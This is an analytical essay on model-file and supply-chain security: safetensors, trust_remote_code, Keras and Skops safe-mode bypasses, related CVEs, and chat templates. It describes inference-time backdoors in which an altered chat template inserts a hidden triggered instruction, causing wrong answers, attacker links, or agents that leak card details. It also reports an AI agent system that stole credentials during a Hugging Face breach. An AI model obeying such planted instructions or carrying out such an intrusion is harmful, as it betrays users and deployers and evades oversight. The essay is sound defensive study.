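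Much of the gain in the BLOOM case comes from lazy loading, or reading only the parts of a file that a program needs. The header gives the position of every tensor, so each processor can read its own share directly. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to read only some columns of a tensor. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how a website can list a model's tensors and their shapes without downloading the weights. These advantages are no longer unique to safetensors, since PyTorch's own load function now has an option for lazy loading.

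Casey and colleagues also examined 418 online discussions of safetensors (coincidentally the same as the number of commits). Developers compared its safety with pickle's, but many discussions were about practical matters such as loading files and fixing errors. One developer said the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster into a popular image-generation interface.

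Nobody has measured how much of the adoption was due to speed. The repository histories suggest that convenience mattered more than speed or safety in older projects, because nearly all the owners who switched accepted a file that somebody else had made. Hugging Face created and promoted the format for safety, but speed probably made the new default easier to accept, since it benefited even people who had never thought about malicious models.

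### The conversion service

Someone has to open a pickle file to convert it to safetensors, so conversion moves the risk from later users to whoever runs the converter. Hugging Face offered a public conversion service that accepted any public repository.

The auditors pointed out this danger in 2023. The conversion script used PyTorch's unrestricted loader, so a malicious model could run code on the computer doing the conversion. They left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face used the script on its hub. They recommended adding a warning in the short term and, if possible, switching to PyTorch's restricted loader later. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

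A warning helps a person who runs the script at home, but nobody reads it when an automatic service runs the script. Casey and colleagues report that in February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer published a way to hijack the conversion service by exploiting how it loaded models. They don't report any real attack that used this method. The service was an attractive target because it sent proposals to thousands of repositories from a single official account that owners had reason to trust.

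Casey and colleagues saw 131 conversions on March 27 of the following month. They suspect Hugging Face had released a repaired version of the tool, but they found no firm evidence.

### Support in PyTorch

PyTorch's save function still uses pickle by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), last updated in May, doesn't mention safetensors, but it does describe a safer way to load pickle files. Since version 2.6, the load function permits only approved functions unless the user chooses otherwise. PyTorch users can save safetensors files with a couple of lines of code after installing the separate library.

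The exception is a part of PyTorch that lets many processes save and load a very large model in parallel. PyTorch added safetensors support there so that users of torchtune, its library for training existing models further, could exchange files directly with Hugging Face. The release notes for PyTorch 2.8 list this support as unstable. At first it didn't work well for models split across several processes, but documentation from VeOmni, a model-training project, describes PyTorch code that merges the pieces.

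Hugging Face said in April 2026 that it was working with the PyTorch team so that safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core". Safetensors can't simply replace pickle, because PyTorch's save function accepts many kinds of Python object besides tensors. PyTorch also lets two tensors share memory, so that changing one changes the other, and its save function preserves that link. Safetensors doesn't allow tensors to overlap in the file, so PyTorch would have to record the link somewhere else.

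### What a safetensors file does not guarantee

The checks in the table above do not cover how a model behaves. If someone trained a model to give harmful answers in certain situations, its file would pass all of them, and the problem would appear only when someone used the model.

The format also doesn't prove who made the file. Anyone can put a publisher's name in the metadata, and the specification has no cryptographic signature that would expose a false one. The identifying mark that the auditors recommended wouldn't have helped, because it was meant to show the file's type. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and replaces the weights, the new safetensors file will look as valid as the old one.

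A repository with safetensors weights can still contain other files that carry risks, such as Python code, a chat template or a small pickle file of training settings. A "safetensors" label on a model's page describes only how the publisher stored the weights, so it doesn't show that the whole download is safe.

If a publisher keeps an old pickle copy and updates only one of the two files, users also get different models depending on which file their software loads. Casey and colleagues recommend deleting the old copy, which would remove the danger for everyone but break the model for anyone whose software can't read safetensors. Hugging Face had the same concern in 2023, when it delayed making safetensors the default format for saving models until more users had software that could open the new files.

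## Code and configuration that arrive with the weights

Safetensors files omit the network's structure, which comes from an installed library, Python files that the publisher wrote, or a configuration file that specifies what the library should build. The Python files and the configuration file can make loading unsafe even if the weights are harmless.

### Two distinctions between formats

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies the formats of five popular machine learning frameworks by how they represent the model and whether they are self-contained. Code-based formats such as pickle store a program's own objects, while data-based formats describe the model in a notation such as JSON. A self-contained format includes everything needed to restore the whole model. With other formats, the user has to get the architecture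 separately.

| | Contains the whole model | Needs the architecture from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Code-based | A complete PyTorch model saved with pickle | PyTorch weights opened with the restricted loader |
| Data-based | Keras's .keras files, Skops, ONNX, TensorFlow's SavedModel | Keras weights-only files, safetensors |

Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors for future research, but by their definitions it belongs at the bottom right.

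A safe file format doesn't guarantee safe loading in either of the data-based groups. Someone who downloads only weights still has to run architecture code, and if that code comes from a stranger, the original risk returns. A self-contained file avoids the separate download, but the loader has to turn a description into working objects, and an attacker can do more with a file that can describe more kinds of object.

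Some self-contained formats limit this risk by restricting what a file can contain. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, normally allows only a fixed list of mathematical operations. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, always uses the same structure, so its JSON files hold no executable code. These restrictions also make the formats less flexible. Many models from scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, can't be converted to ONNX, which is also poorly suited to further training. TensorFlow's SavedModel format is also data-based, but it allows much more, and TensorFlow's developers warn that loading an untrusted SavedModel is insecure.

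Digregorio and colleagues conclude that loading an untrusted model carries the same risks as running untrusted software. Given their own analysis, that seems too strong for ONNX and XGBoost, but it fits the formats that can describe almost any Python object.

### Safe weights that need the publisher's Python

Suppose a researcher invents a new way for a language model to keep track of word order. The weights are useless without code that applies the new method, and no library has that code yet. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains how to upload the code with the model, so that other people can use it without writing the architecture themselves or waiting for a library to add it.

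The Transformers library runs Python code that comes with the weights only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts, so it can read the user's files and send them elsewhere. Using safetensors weights or a restricted pickle loader does not prevent this, because the code is in ordinary Python files.

The permission can also cover code written after the user grants it. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library fetches the version called "main" unless the user names another. A publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can therefore replace code that the user has already reviewed. Hugging Face recommends loading a specific commit, which prevents later changes from reaching the user but doesn't help if that commit was already malicious.

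Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom code on five platforms and examined what each platform did to protect users as of October 2025:

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Documented safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automated scans, warnings, badges for verified organizations |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | Community guidelines |
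| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | Warning after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review contributions |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | Prompt asking whether to trust the repository |

The badges on Hugging Face confirm an organization's identity but provide no information about its code. None of the platforms has a comprehensive sandbox to isolate custom code from the rest of the computer during loading. OpenMMLab's human review is the strictest admission process, but it would be hard to apply to two million repositories.

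The counts are approximate. On the three large hubs, Siddiq and colleagues looked for a "custom code" tag or certain file names, so they probably included some repositories that have such a file but don't need it. They also counted repositories rather than downloads, and a small share of repositories could account for much or little of the total use.

The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute surges in this number to major releases, such as DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Llama 4 and Qwen 3 in April. This is conjecture based on matching dates. They did not report checking which models the new repositories were based on, and Qwen 3 came out on April 29, too late to explain much of that month's total. They attribute a spike on OpenCSG in August 2024 to a new feature for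 copying repositories in bulk from other sites, which is plausible but also untested.

### What the custom code contains

Not every Python file in a repository runs when someone loads the model. Siddiq and colleagues traced the calls from the files where loading starts and kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They then ran four tools that inspect code without executing it. The results for Hugging Face were:

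| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | Use of `assert`, a low-severity issue (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 4.60% | Unsafe loading of saved objects (65% of classified weaknesses) |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | Comparing secrets in a way that could leak them through timing (98% of alerts) |
| YARA | 6.98% | Match with a 3D graphics file format (83% of matches) |

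Most of these findings are minor. Bandit's most frequent high-severity warning appeared 56 times among roughly 95,000 findings. YARA searches for patterns associated with malware, but its main matches were file formats and references to virtual machines. The study's conclusion describes the virtual machine references as malicious code, but its results section more convincingly describes them as not confirmed malicious behaviour.

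Semgrep's result is more relevant to the claim about safe formats because its rules mostly flagged code that uses pickle or PyTorch's pickle-based functions. A publisher can store the main weights in safetensors and still supply a Python file that loads a pickle.

Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL mainly look for mistakes that an outsider could exploit. A hostile publisher doesn't need a mistake, because the user has already agreed to run the code. The low number of serious warnings is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. Siddiq and colleagues also tried four scanners designed for malware or model files, including PickleScan and ModelScan. These scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, but this is also weak evidence because they mostly inspect saved model files.

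Some developers misunderstand what `trust_remote_code` permits. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 relevant discussions, mostly on GitHub, and found that some people thought it only allowed the library to read metadata. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model. Some developers avoided the option by copying a repository and editing its code, which left them to maintain the copy. The researchers found the discussions by searching for the option's name or its PyTorch Hub equivalent, so the results don't show how common these misunderstandings are.

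An attacker can also skip the option and ask the user to run a script. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that contained a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

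### JSON files that behave like code

Keras is a library for building neural networks. Its .keras files contain a JSON description of the layers, which the library uses to rebuild the network. Keras also supports Lambda layers, which can hold Python code from the publisher. Since version 2.13, a setting called `safe_mode` has blocked such code from loading by default.

Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, does a similar job for scikit-learn models. It lists any object types that aren't already trusted, and the user has to approve them before the model loads.

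Digregorio and colleagues examined the source code of both libraries by hand and found three vulnerabilities in each. All six allowed a malicious model to run arbitrary code during loading. One was in the tool that writes Skops's model cards. These were the other five:

| Affected feature | What was wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras: rebuilding layers | Keras did too little to check that a named item was a layer | Keras 3.9 restricts imports to trusted modules |
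| Keras: Lambda layers | A model could misuse Keras's own functions to get around safe mode | Stricter checks on imported items, and a blocklist of internal functions |
| Keras: older HDF5 files | Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting | Keras 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files |
| Skops: object methods | The check did not cover everything the loader used | Skops 0.12.0 checks the actual object and shows the method to the user |
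| Skops: operator functions | The loader could use a different function from the one the user had approved | Skops 0.12.0 requires the stated source to match the real one |

JSON has no instruction for running a program, but Keras and Skops created a danger by using names in the JSON to find and call Python functions, much as pickle's import and call steps do. The format made loading safer only to the extent that the libraries checked those names, and the second Keras flaw bypassed the check that had fixed the first.

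The HDF5 flaw led to a disagreement about what safe mode was supposed to guarantee. Google's open-source security team, which coordinates vulnerability reports for Keras, marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier users can rely on to stop an attack. It also said that Python could not really offer a safe mode for untrusted models, and that the Keras team might disagree. The researchers then contacted the Keras team, which accepted the report and extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

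Both responses are reasonable. The repair closed an easy route to code execution, and Google's security team was probably right that others would remain. But users who go by the setting's name will expect more protection than the security team was willing to defend.

Fixes also take time to reach users. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9 came out in March 2025, two versions from 2023 were downloaded 1.1 million and 900,000 times. Digregorio and colleagues present these figures only as a hint, since downloads don't show how people use the software.

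Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, the researchers also uploaded their demonstration files to the Hugging Face hub, with the company's permission. The hub labelled both .skops attack files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format, but it labelled Keras models with harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe". The final label is the most severe result from any scanner, so a file in an unsupported format can get the same label as one that passed every scan.

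### How security labels affect trust

To find out how people respond to settings like `safe_mode`, Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine learning practitioners recruited through social media and direct contact. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, 53 had experience loading or sharing models, and the analysis covers only them. Thirty-three worked mainly in machine learning or AI, and nine in cybersecurity.

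Each person rated how comfortable they would feel running four short programs, on a scale from 1 to 10, and chose reasons for any discomfort. Two programs loaded a Keras model, one with safe mode off and one with it on. The other two loaded a PyTorch model, with and without `weights_only`, the setting that turns on the restricted loader.

| Setting | Average comfort, off → on | Worried about code execution, off → on |
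|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 → 7.8 | 44 (83%) → 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 → 7.0 | 28 (53%) → 13 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the effect was much larger for Keras. Half of the eight people who still worried about Keras worked in cybersecurity. Among the 44 respondents from other fields, 40 reported no concern about code execution once safe mode was on. In a separate question, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

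Some of this extra comfort is justified, because safe mode blocks a known attack. But concern nearly disappeared outside cybersecurity, which is hard to defend given the flaws the researchers found.

The survey can't show how much of the effect came from the word "safe" because it didn't test the same Keras setting under a neutral name. The PyTorch question also mentioned that respondents would need to get the model's code separately, which may have worried them. People were less comfortable with `safe_mode=False` than with `weights_only=False`, although both can allow arbitrary code to run. This suggests that names matter, since the first sounds like a warning and the second like a technical choice. The survey had only 53 respondents, who weren't randomly sampled, so the exact percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

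### When turning custom code off didn't work

In 2026, researchers reported several flaws that let a model run its publisher's code even without `trust_remote_code=True`. Many organizations forbid that setting and assume that the default protects them.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious field in config.json make the library run code even though the user had not allowed it. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says it affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because it traced when the vulnerable code entered the library.

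It counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions over roughly six months, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The smaller number is a better guide to how many installations were at risk, although neither is a count of people or attacks. Pluto Security notes that `kernels` is common on servers with graphics processors, which often hold valuable credentials. Nearly three months after the March fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

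Transformers 5.2.0 had a related problem with LightGlue, an image-matching model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration and used it for part of the model, even if the user had explicitly refused remote code. The publisher could therefore grant a permission that only the user should control.

vLLM needed three rounds of repairs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a configuration class for one model that fetched and ran code from a repository. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), from January, covers a broader failure to check the user's choice when the server started. In March, OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) reported that the code for two models still turned `trust_remote_code` on for some components. The earlier fixes had missed them because they used different routes to the same loading functions.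 Version 0.18.0 fixed the March flaw.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation and similar models, had a more general fault. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reported that a malicious repository could get past the library's trust check and run code on the user's machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so the check could miss code that the loader later ran. Hugging Face fixed this on May 1 by moving the check to the loading step. This is more robust than fixing each route separately, because every route that uses the loading step has to pass the check.

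*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, describes a less serious flaw. Transformers saved one kind of custom Python file before asking for permission, and the file stayed on the disk even if the user said no. The library did not run the file without consent, but CERT/CC warned that a later trusted load might use the saved copy.

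Configuration stored in a safetensors file's metadata can also be dangerous if the software that reads it acts on it. In January 2026, Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks security research group, described flaws in three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce, and a team at Apple and a Swiss university. All three passed model metadata to Hydra, a tool that creates whatever Python object a configuration names. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT EXDIR 101* lists safetensors among the formats whose metadata can carry such instructions. The developers had patched all three libraries by mid-2025, and there was no sign of attacks as of December, according to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*.

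Attackers have exploited this kind of weakness in datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers. The code ran through a loader that accepted remote code and a dataset configuration that the server processed as a template. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, then stole credentials and reached several internal clusters. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had driven the intrusion. Hugging Face closed both routes and found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets.

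## Chat templates: programs that write the model's input

In Keras and Skops, JSON descriptions became dangerous because the libraries used them to look up functions. A chat template is a program by design. It turns the list of messages into the model's input text, and the engine runs it again for every new message. Most publishers write their templates in Jinja, a language web developers use to fill pages with data.

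Chat templates can cause problems in three ways. An engine can use the wrong template for a model. A template can run commands on the computer that hosts the model. A template can also produce only text, as it normally does, but include instructions that neither the user nor the deployer asked for.

### One conversation in two formats

Suppose an application sends a system message, "Answer in French", and a user message, "What is the capital of Peru?" The table shows, in order, what two templates write. One uses ChatML, the format that Qwen models use. The other is for Zephyr, a chat model that Hugging Face trained from Mistral's base model.

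| | ChatML format | Zephyr format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening marker, the word "system", line break | System marker, line break |
| 2 | Answer in French | Answer in French |
| 3 | Closing marker, line break | End marker, line break |
| 4 | Opening marker, the word "user", line break | User marker, line break |
| 5 | What is the capital of Peru? | What is the capital of Peru? |
| 6 | Closing marker, line break | End marker, line break |
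| 7 | Opening marker, the word "assistant", line break | Assistant marker, line break |

The basic ChatML template is a one-line loop that writes the opening marker, the role's name, the content and the closing marker for each message. Because the role's name is ordinary text, a developer can add a new role without inventing a marker, whereas Zephyr needs a separate marker for each role. Mistral's own chat model, trained from the same base as Zephyr, marks the start and end of each user message and puts nothing in front of the answer.

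Row 7 is optional. An engine requests it to get a reply, and trainers leave it out when they prepare data. Hugging Face warns that without this row, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

### From ChatML to a program in every repository

OpenAI introduced ChatML (Chat Markup Language) at the start of March 2023 as a format for its own models, alongside the ChatGPT API. Rickard (2023) noted at the time in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* that the API did not yet include the format. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of a prompt, and the format would keep changing.

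Some developers of open models adopted it, and others made up their own formats. For a while, the Transformers library stored the format in the code for each model class, so every Llama model got the same one, even if its trainer had used another. Otherwise, a developer had to find the format in the model card, if it was documented, and reproduce it by hand.

In October 2023, Hugging Face began storing a Jinja template with each model's tokenizer. In its announcement, Hugging Face called a single standard "an excellent idea" but too late, because several important models already used incompatible formats. It recommended ChatML for new models as the closest thing to a standard. *ChatMLTemplate*, a page in PyTorch's documentation for the training library torchtune, describes ChatML as the default for Hugging Face models.

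The company had considered a simpler alternative to programs, in which publishers would list a prefix and a suffix for each role. That would be enough for both formats in the table, but several other models needed awkward workarounds. The company also expected publishers to find new uses for templates, and said that built-in checks and logic would have "enormous power in the hands of adventurous users".

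Chat templates have gained new uses. A current template may describe the tools a model can use, place images in the text, or switch reasoning on and off. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template turns reasoning off by opening the assistant's turn with an empty reasoning section, so the model starts with the answer. The template for Google's Gemma 4 runs to about 250 lines, according to NobodyWho. Some models come with a second template for conversations that involve tools.

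Moving templates into the repositories let publishers support a new format without waiting for the library to change. It also meant that anyone who uploads a model, including a re-publisher, supplies a program that other people's software runs. In GGUF files, the template is stored as text in the metadata. About 40% of the GGUF models that Hugging Face checked in May 2024 had one. *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey by Hodgkinson from the data-analysis company Splunk, reports that nearly all of them did by January 2026.

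### Using the wrong template

Two of the three sample templates in Hugging Face's announcement lack the line that ends a condition, so Jinja would reject them as printed and give an error message. If an engine uses a valid template that doesn't match the model, the model still answers, but less well, and the software reports no error.

Mismatches arise in several ways. Someone may fine-tune a model on conversations in one format and publish it with the template for another. A repository may have no template, so the deployer has to guess. An engine may also apply the right template but produce two start-of-text markers, because the template includes one and many tokenizers automatically add another.

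Even the official template can be faulty. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a Hugging Face repository, offers a replacement for the templates of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. The replacement, which has reached version 22.3, is meant to fix rendering errors and stop agents from stalling. Some of these problems depend on the engine, because engines have their own implementations of Jinja, which don't all support the same features.

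Hugging Face warns strongly about mismatch, but neither its announcement nor its current documentation gives figures. Its *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) raised the question of whether the damage shows up in benchmark scores at all. By September 2024, the company's public leaderboard for open models had begun to support chat templates.

Differences between engines seem to matter little in simple conversations. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, ran three models, each with its correct template, in four engines. For any one model, accuracy on 500 factual questions varied by at most 2.2 percentage points between engines. These were single questions without tools, so the test would have missed faults in the more complicated parts of a template.

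The expected format can also matter for safety. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model may comply with requests it would otherwise refuse when they are in an unfamiliar format.

### Templates that run code on the host

Jinja normally runs inside a Python program. Without restrictions, a template can use the messages it receives to reach Python functions unrelated to text, including ones that run commands. Jinja has a sandbox, a restricted mode meant to prevent this, but the engine's developers have to use it.

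llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, took the chat template from a GGUF file's metadata and rendered it without a sandbox, according to *CVE-2024-34359 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A malicious file could therefore run its author's code on the user's machine, even though its weights were plain numbers. GitLab's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity and lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. Version 0.2.72 fixed it, according to Safety's *PyPi* (2024).

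Within two weeks of the advisory in May 2024, Hugging Face had checked more than 116,000 GGUF models on its hub. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) describes a program that downloaded only the start of each file, where the template is, then ran the template in a sandbox and searched for suspicious text. It found one dangerous template, which belonged to the researcher who had reported the flaw. The text search flagged about 70 others, all of which turned out to be harmless.

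This is good evidence that attackers weren't using the flaw widely at the time. But the check might have missed a template that misbehaves only in certain conversations. It also covered only code that attacks the host, so a template that inserted a misleading instruction in plain English could have passed.

Nearly two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, another inference engine. CERT/CC reported in April 2026 that SGLang's component for ranking documents by relevance rendered templates without a sandbox, and it recommended using Jinja's. As of April 27, CERT/CC had received no reply or patch from SGLang's maintainers. The fix is well understood, but each engine needs it separately, everywhere it renders a template.

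### Templates that change what the model is told

A sandbox doesn't stop a template from writing bad instructions, because it has to let the template write text. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) first described how someone could exploit this. Ariel Fogel works at Pillar Security, a company that sells protection against files with such templates. The 2025 work covered one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The larger study by Fogel and colleagues expands *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, a paper listed by the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

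The attacker in the study takes a GGUF model, alters only its template and republishes it. The altered template adds a hidden instruction if a certain phrase appears in the conversation, and otherwise writes the same text as the original. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, but the attacker needs no access to the model's training or to the victim's computer to plant it.

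Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. In the main experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions in each of these four conditions, and the hidden instruction was meant to make it give plausible wrong answers.

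Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. The phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average. The altered template's small effect alone is partly by construction, since both templates give the model the same text when the trigger is absent.

Larger models generally followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones from the same family:

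| Family | Parameters (billions) | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 72%, 92%, 96%, 97% | 19%, 10%, 7%, 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3, 7, 72 | 90%, 92%, 90% | 17%, 10%, 2% |
| Qwen 3 | 4, 8 | 90%, 93% | 68%, 30% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 90%, 94%, 94% | 11%, 5%, 5% |

Fogel and colleagues conclude that better instruction-following makes a model easier to exploit this way, though they don't claim to have shown a causal link. They cite scores on SORRY-Bench, an odd choice because it measures whether models refuse unsafe requests. The pattern in the table is better evidence, and although none of the 18 models came out after 2025, it gives little reason to expect newer ones to resist.

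The accuracy figures don't show how many of the wrong answers were convincing. The scoring checked only whether an answer contained the right fact, or something close to that, so a vague answer would also count as wrong. The published examples are convincing, though. In one, a model gives 1881 instead of 1884 as the year the inventor Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web link in the answer. No model did this without the trigger. With it, the average success rate was about 91% for visible links, 81% for links hidden in the answer's code and 68% for encoded ones. The last two figures are less certain because they may come from much smaller samples than reported. Fogel and colleagues say they used 100 prompts per model for encoded links, yet all 18 success rates are exact multiples of 20%. For hidden links, with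 200 prompts, all are multiples of 5%. Such round figures would be very unlikely if every prompt had been scored separately.

The choice of engine made little difference. Three of the models ran in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and their accuracy with the trigger was below 10% in every case. One would expect this, since all four engines ran the same template and gave the model the same text.

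### Agents and their defences

The stakes are higher for agents, models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. Fogel and colleagues tried altered templates on three models in two existing benchmarks for agent security, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

| Model | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | Agent Security Bench, original template |
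|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 16% | 6% |

In AgentDojo, the rate without a trigger never exceeded 0.8%. GPT-OSS-20B had a high starting rate in the other benchmark, probably because it readily used the attacker's tool when the tool's description sounded useful. The altered template roughly doubled that rate.

Qwen3-8B resisted the attacks best, but Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as a safety feature. In about 46% of the AgentDojo attacks that failed against it, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of space before it finished reasoning. It rarely refused outright. Ignoring the instruction still protects the user, even when it happens by accident, but the user can't count on it happening again.

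The benchmarks include defences against prompt injection, which mostly work by marking outside material, such as emails and tool results, as untrusted. These had little effect because the template places its instruction among the trusted system instructions. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but it stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

The researchers also tried altered templates in two popular agent programs. In all four trials with the trigger, a shopping agent sent invented payment card details to the researchers' own server and completed the purchase normally. A coding agent added an outside script to a web application and didn't mention it. Without the trigger, neither agent did anything unusual. This handful of trials shows that the attack can work in real software, but not how often it would.

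Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them, and then removed the models. The published evidence is a screenshot for one model, a version of Phi-4. The result isn't surprising, because the scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and an altered template of this kind contains only ordinary Jinja and English sentences.

### Templates that carry safety instructions

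A publisher can also use a chat template for protection. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from the user's text and label the rest as untrusted. They tested these templates on one model from each family, using 100 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training and 100 harmless questions.

On average, the models refused 61% of the malicious prompts with their normal setup. A system message about safety raised this by 6 percentage points, the new template by 8 and the two together by 12. But Llama refused more with the system message alone (73%) than with both (63%), compared with 56% in its normal setup. With 100 prompts per model, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. In the combined setup, GPT-OSS-20B refused one harmless question and the other models refused none.

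These templates protect a deployer against hostile users. They don't restrain the deployer, who can replace them, and they offer no protection if a re-publisher has altered them.

### Templates in circulation

In response to Pillar Security's 2025 warning, Hodgkinson collected metadata from about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face and reduced it to around 1,200 distinct records, then to roughly 50 unique templates worth reading. None looked malicious. Some differed from the template shown in the repository, but only in style or structure, usually because someone had adapted the model for other software. Hodgkinson describes template attacks as "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

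The survey is reassuring, but it may have covered only a small part of the hub. In April 2026, three months after Hodgkinson's data, Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct templates. By that count, Hodgkinson read less than a tenth of the files, or about one per repository. Hodgkinson also doesn't explain exactly how 1,200 records became 50 templates, so a malicious template could have been dropped before anyone read it.

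Reading only one file per repository is a particular weakness because the files can contain different templates. In 2025, Fogel found that Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first GGUF file. A careful user could read a harmless template on the site and then download a compressed version of the model that contained an altered template.

### Vulnerability or misplaced trust

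Pillar Security reported this to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the issue was how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, received a separate report on June 20 and replied the same day that users are responsible for choosing and reviewing trusted models.

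The companies have a good argument for their position. An altered template crosses no security barrier, since engines are supposed to run the template and models are supposed to follow system instructions. Someone who can upload an altered template can also upload altered weights, which are much harder to inspect. If every model deliberately made to behave badly counted as a software vulnerability, no hub or engine could fix them all. Google's security team reasoned similarly about malicious Keras models.

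Fogel objects that this leaves nobody accountable. Users can't review what they don't see, and LM Studio's page for finding models didn't show templates. The comparison with altered weights also understates the problem, because a template can be changed with only a text editor, while changing a model's behaviour through training takes skill and computing power. Many people who download a GGUF file think they are trusting Meta or Alibaba, and they may regard the re-publisher as someone who merely compressed the model.

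The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Hugging Face and LM Studio are right that a template containing bad instructions isn't a flaw in their software. But a website that shows one template and delivers another is misleading, and only the hub can correct that. LM Studio's answer also depends on the hub, because users can't review templates as it expects if the page they consult is wrong.

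### Comparing a template with the original

Templates are much easier to check than weights because they are readable text. In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) advises organizations to compare a GGUF file's template with the original publisher's version before using the model. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the templates in two GGUF files. It shows whether they are identical, lists the lines that differ and gives an overall similarity score.

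An exact comparison detects every alteration, however well disguised, but it can't show the alteration's purpose. Some changes are legitimate: organizations add their own system messages, and volunteers fix bugs, as in the Qwen templates. Fogel and colleagues concede that flagging every such change would produce too many false alarms to be practical across a whole hub. For one company checking one model, though, reading a few changed lines takes little work.

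The comparison also needs a trustworthy original. A re-publisher may not say which model a file came from, and the original publisher may have deleted its repository or never provided a template. If the original publisher is the attacker, the two templates will match. A match does not show whether someone has altered the weights.

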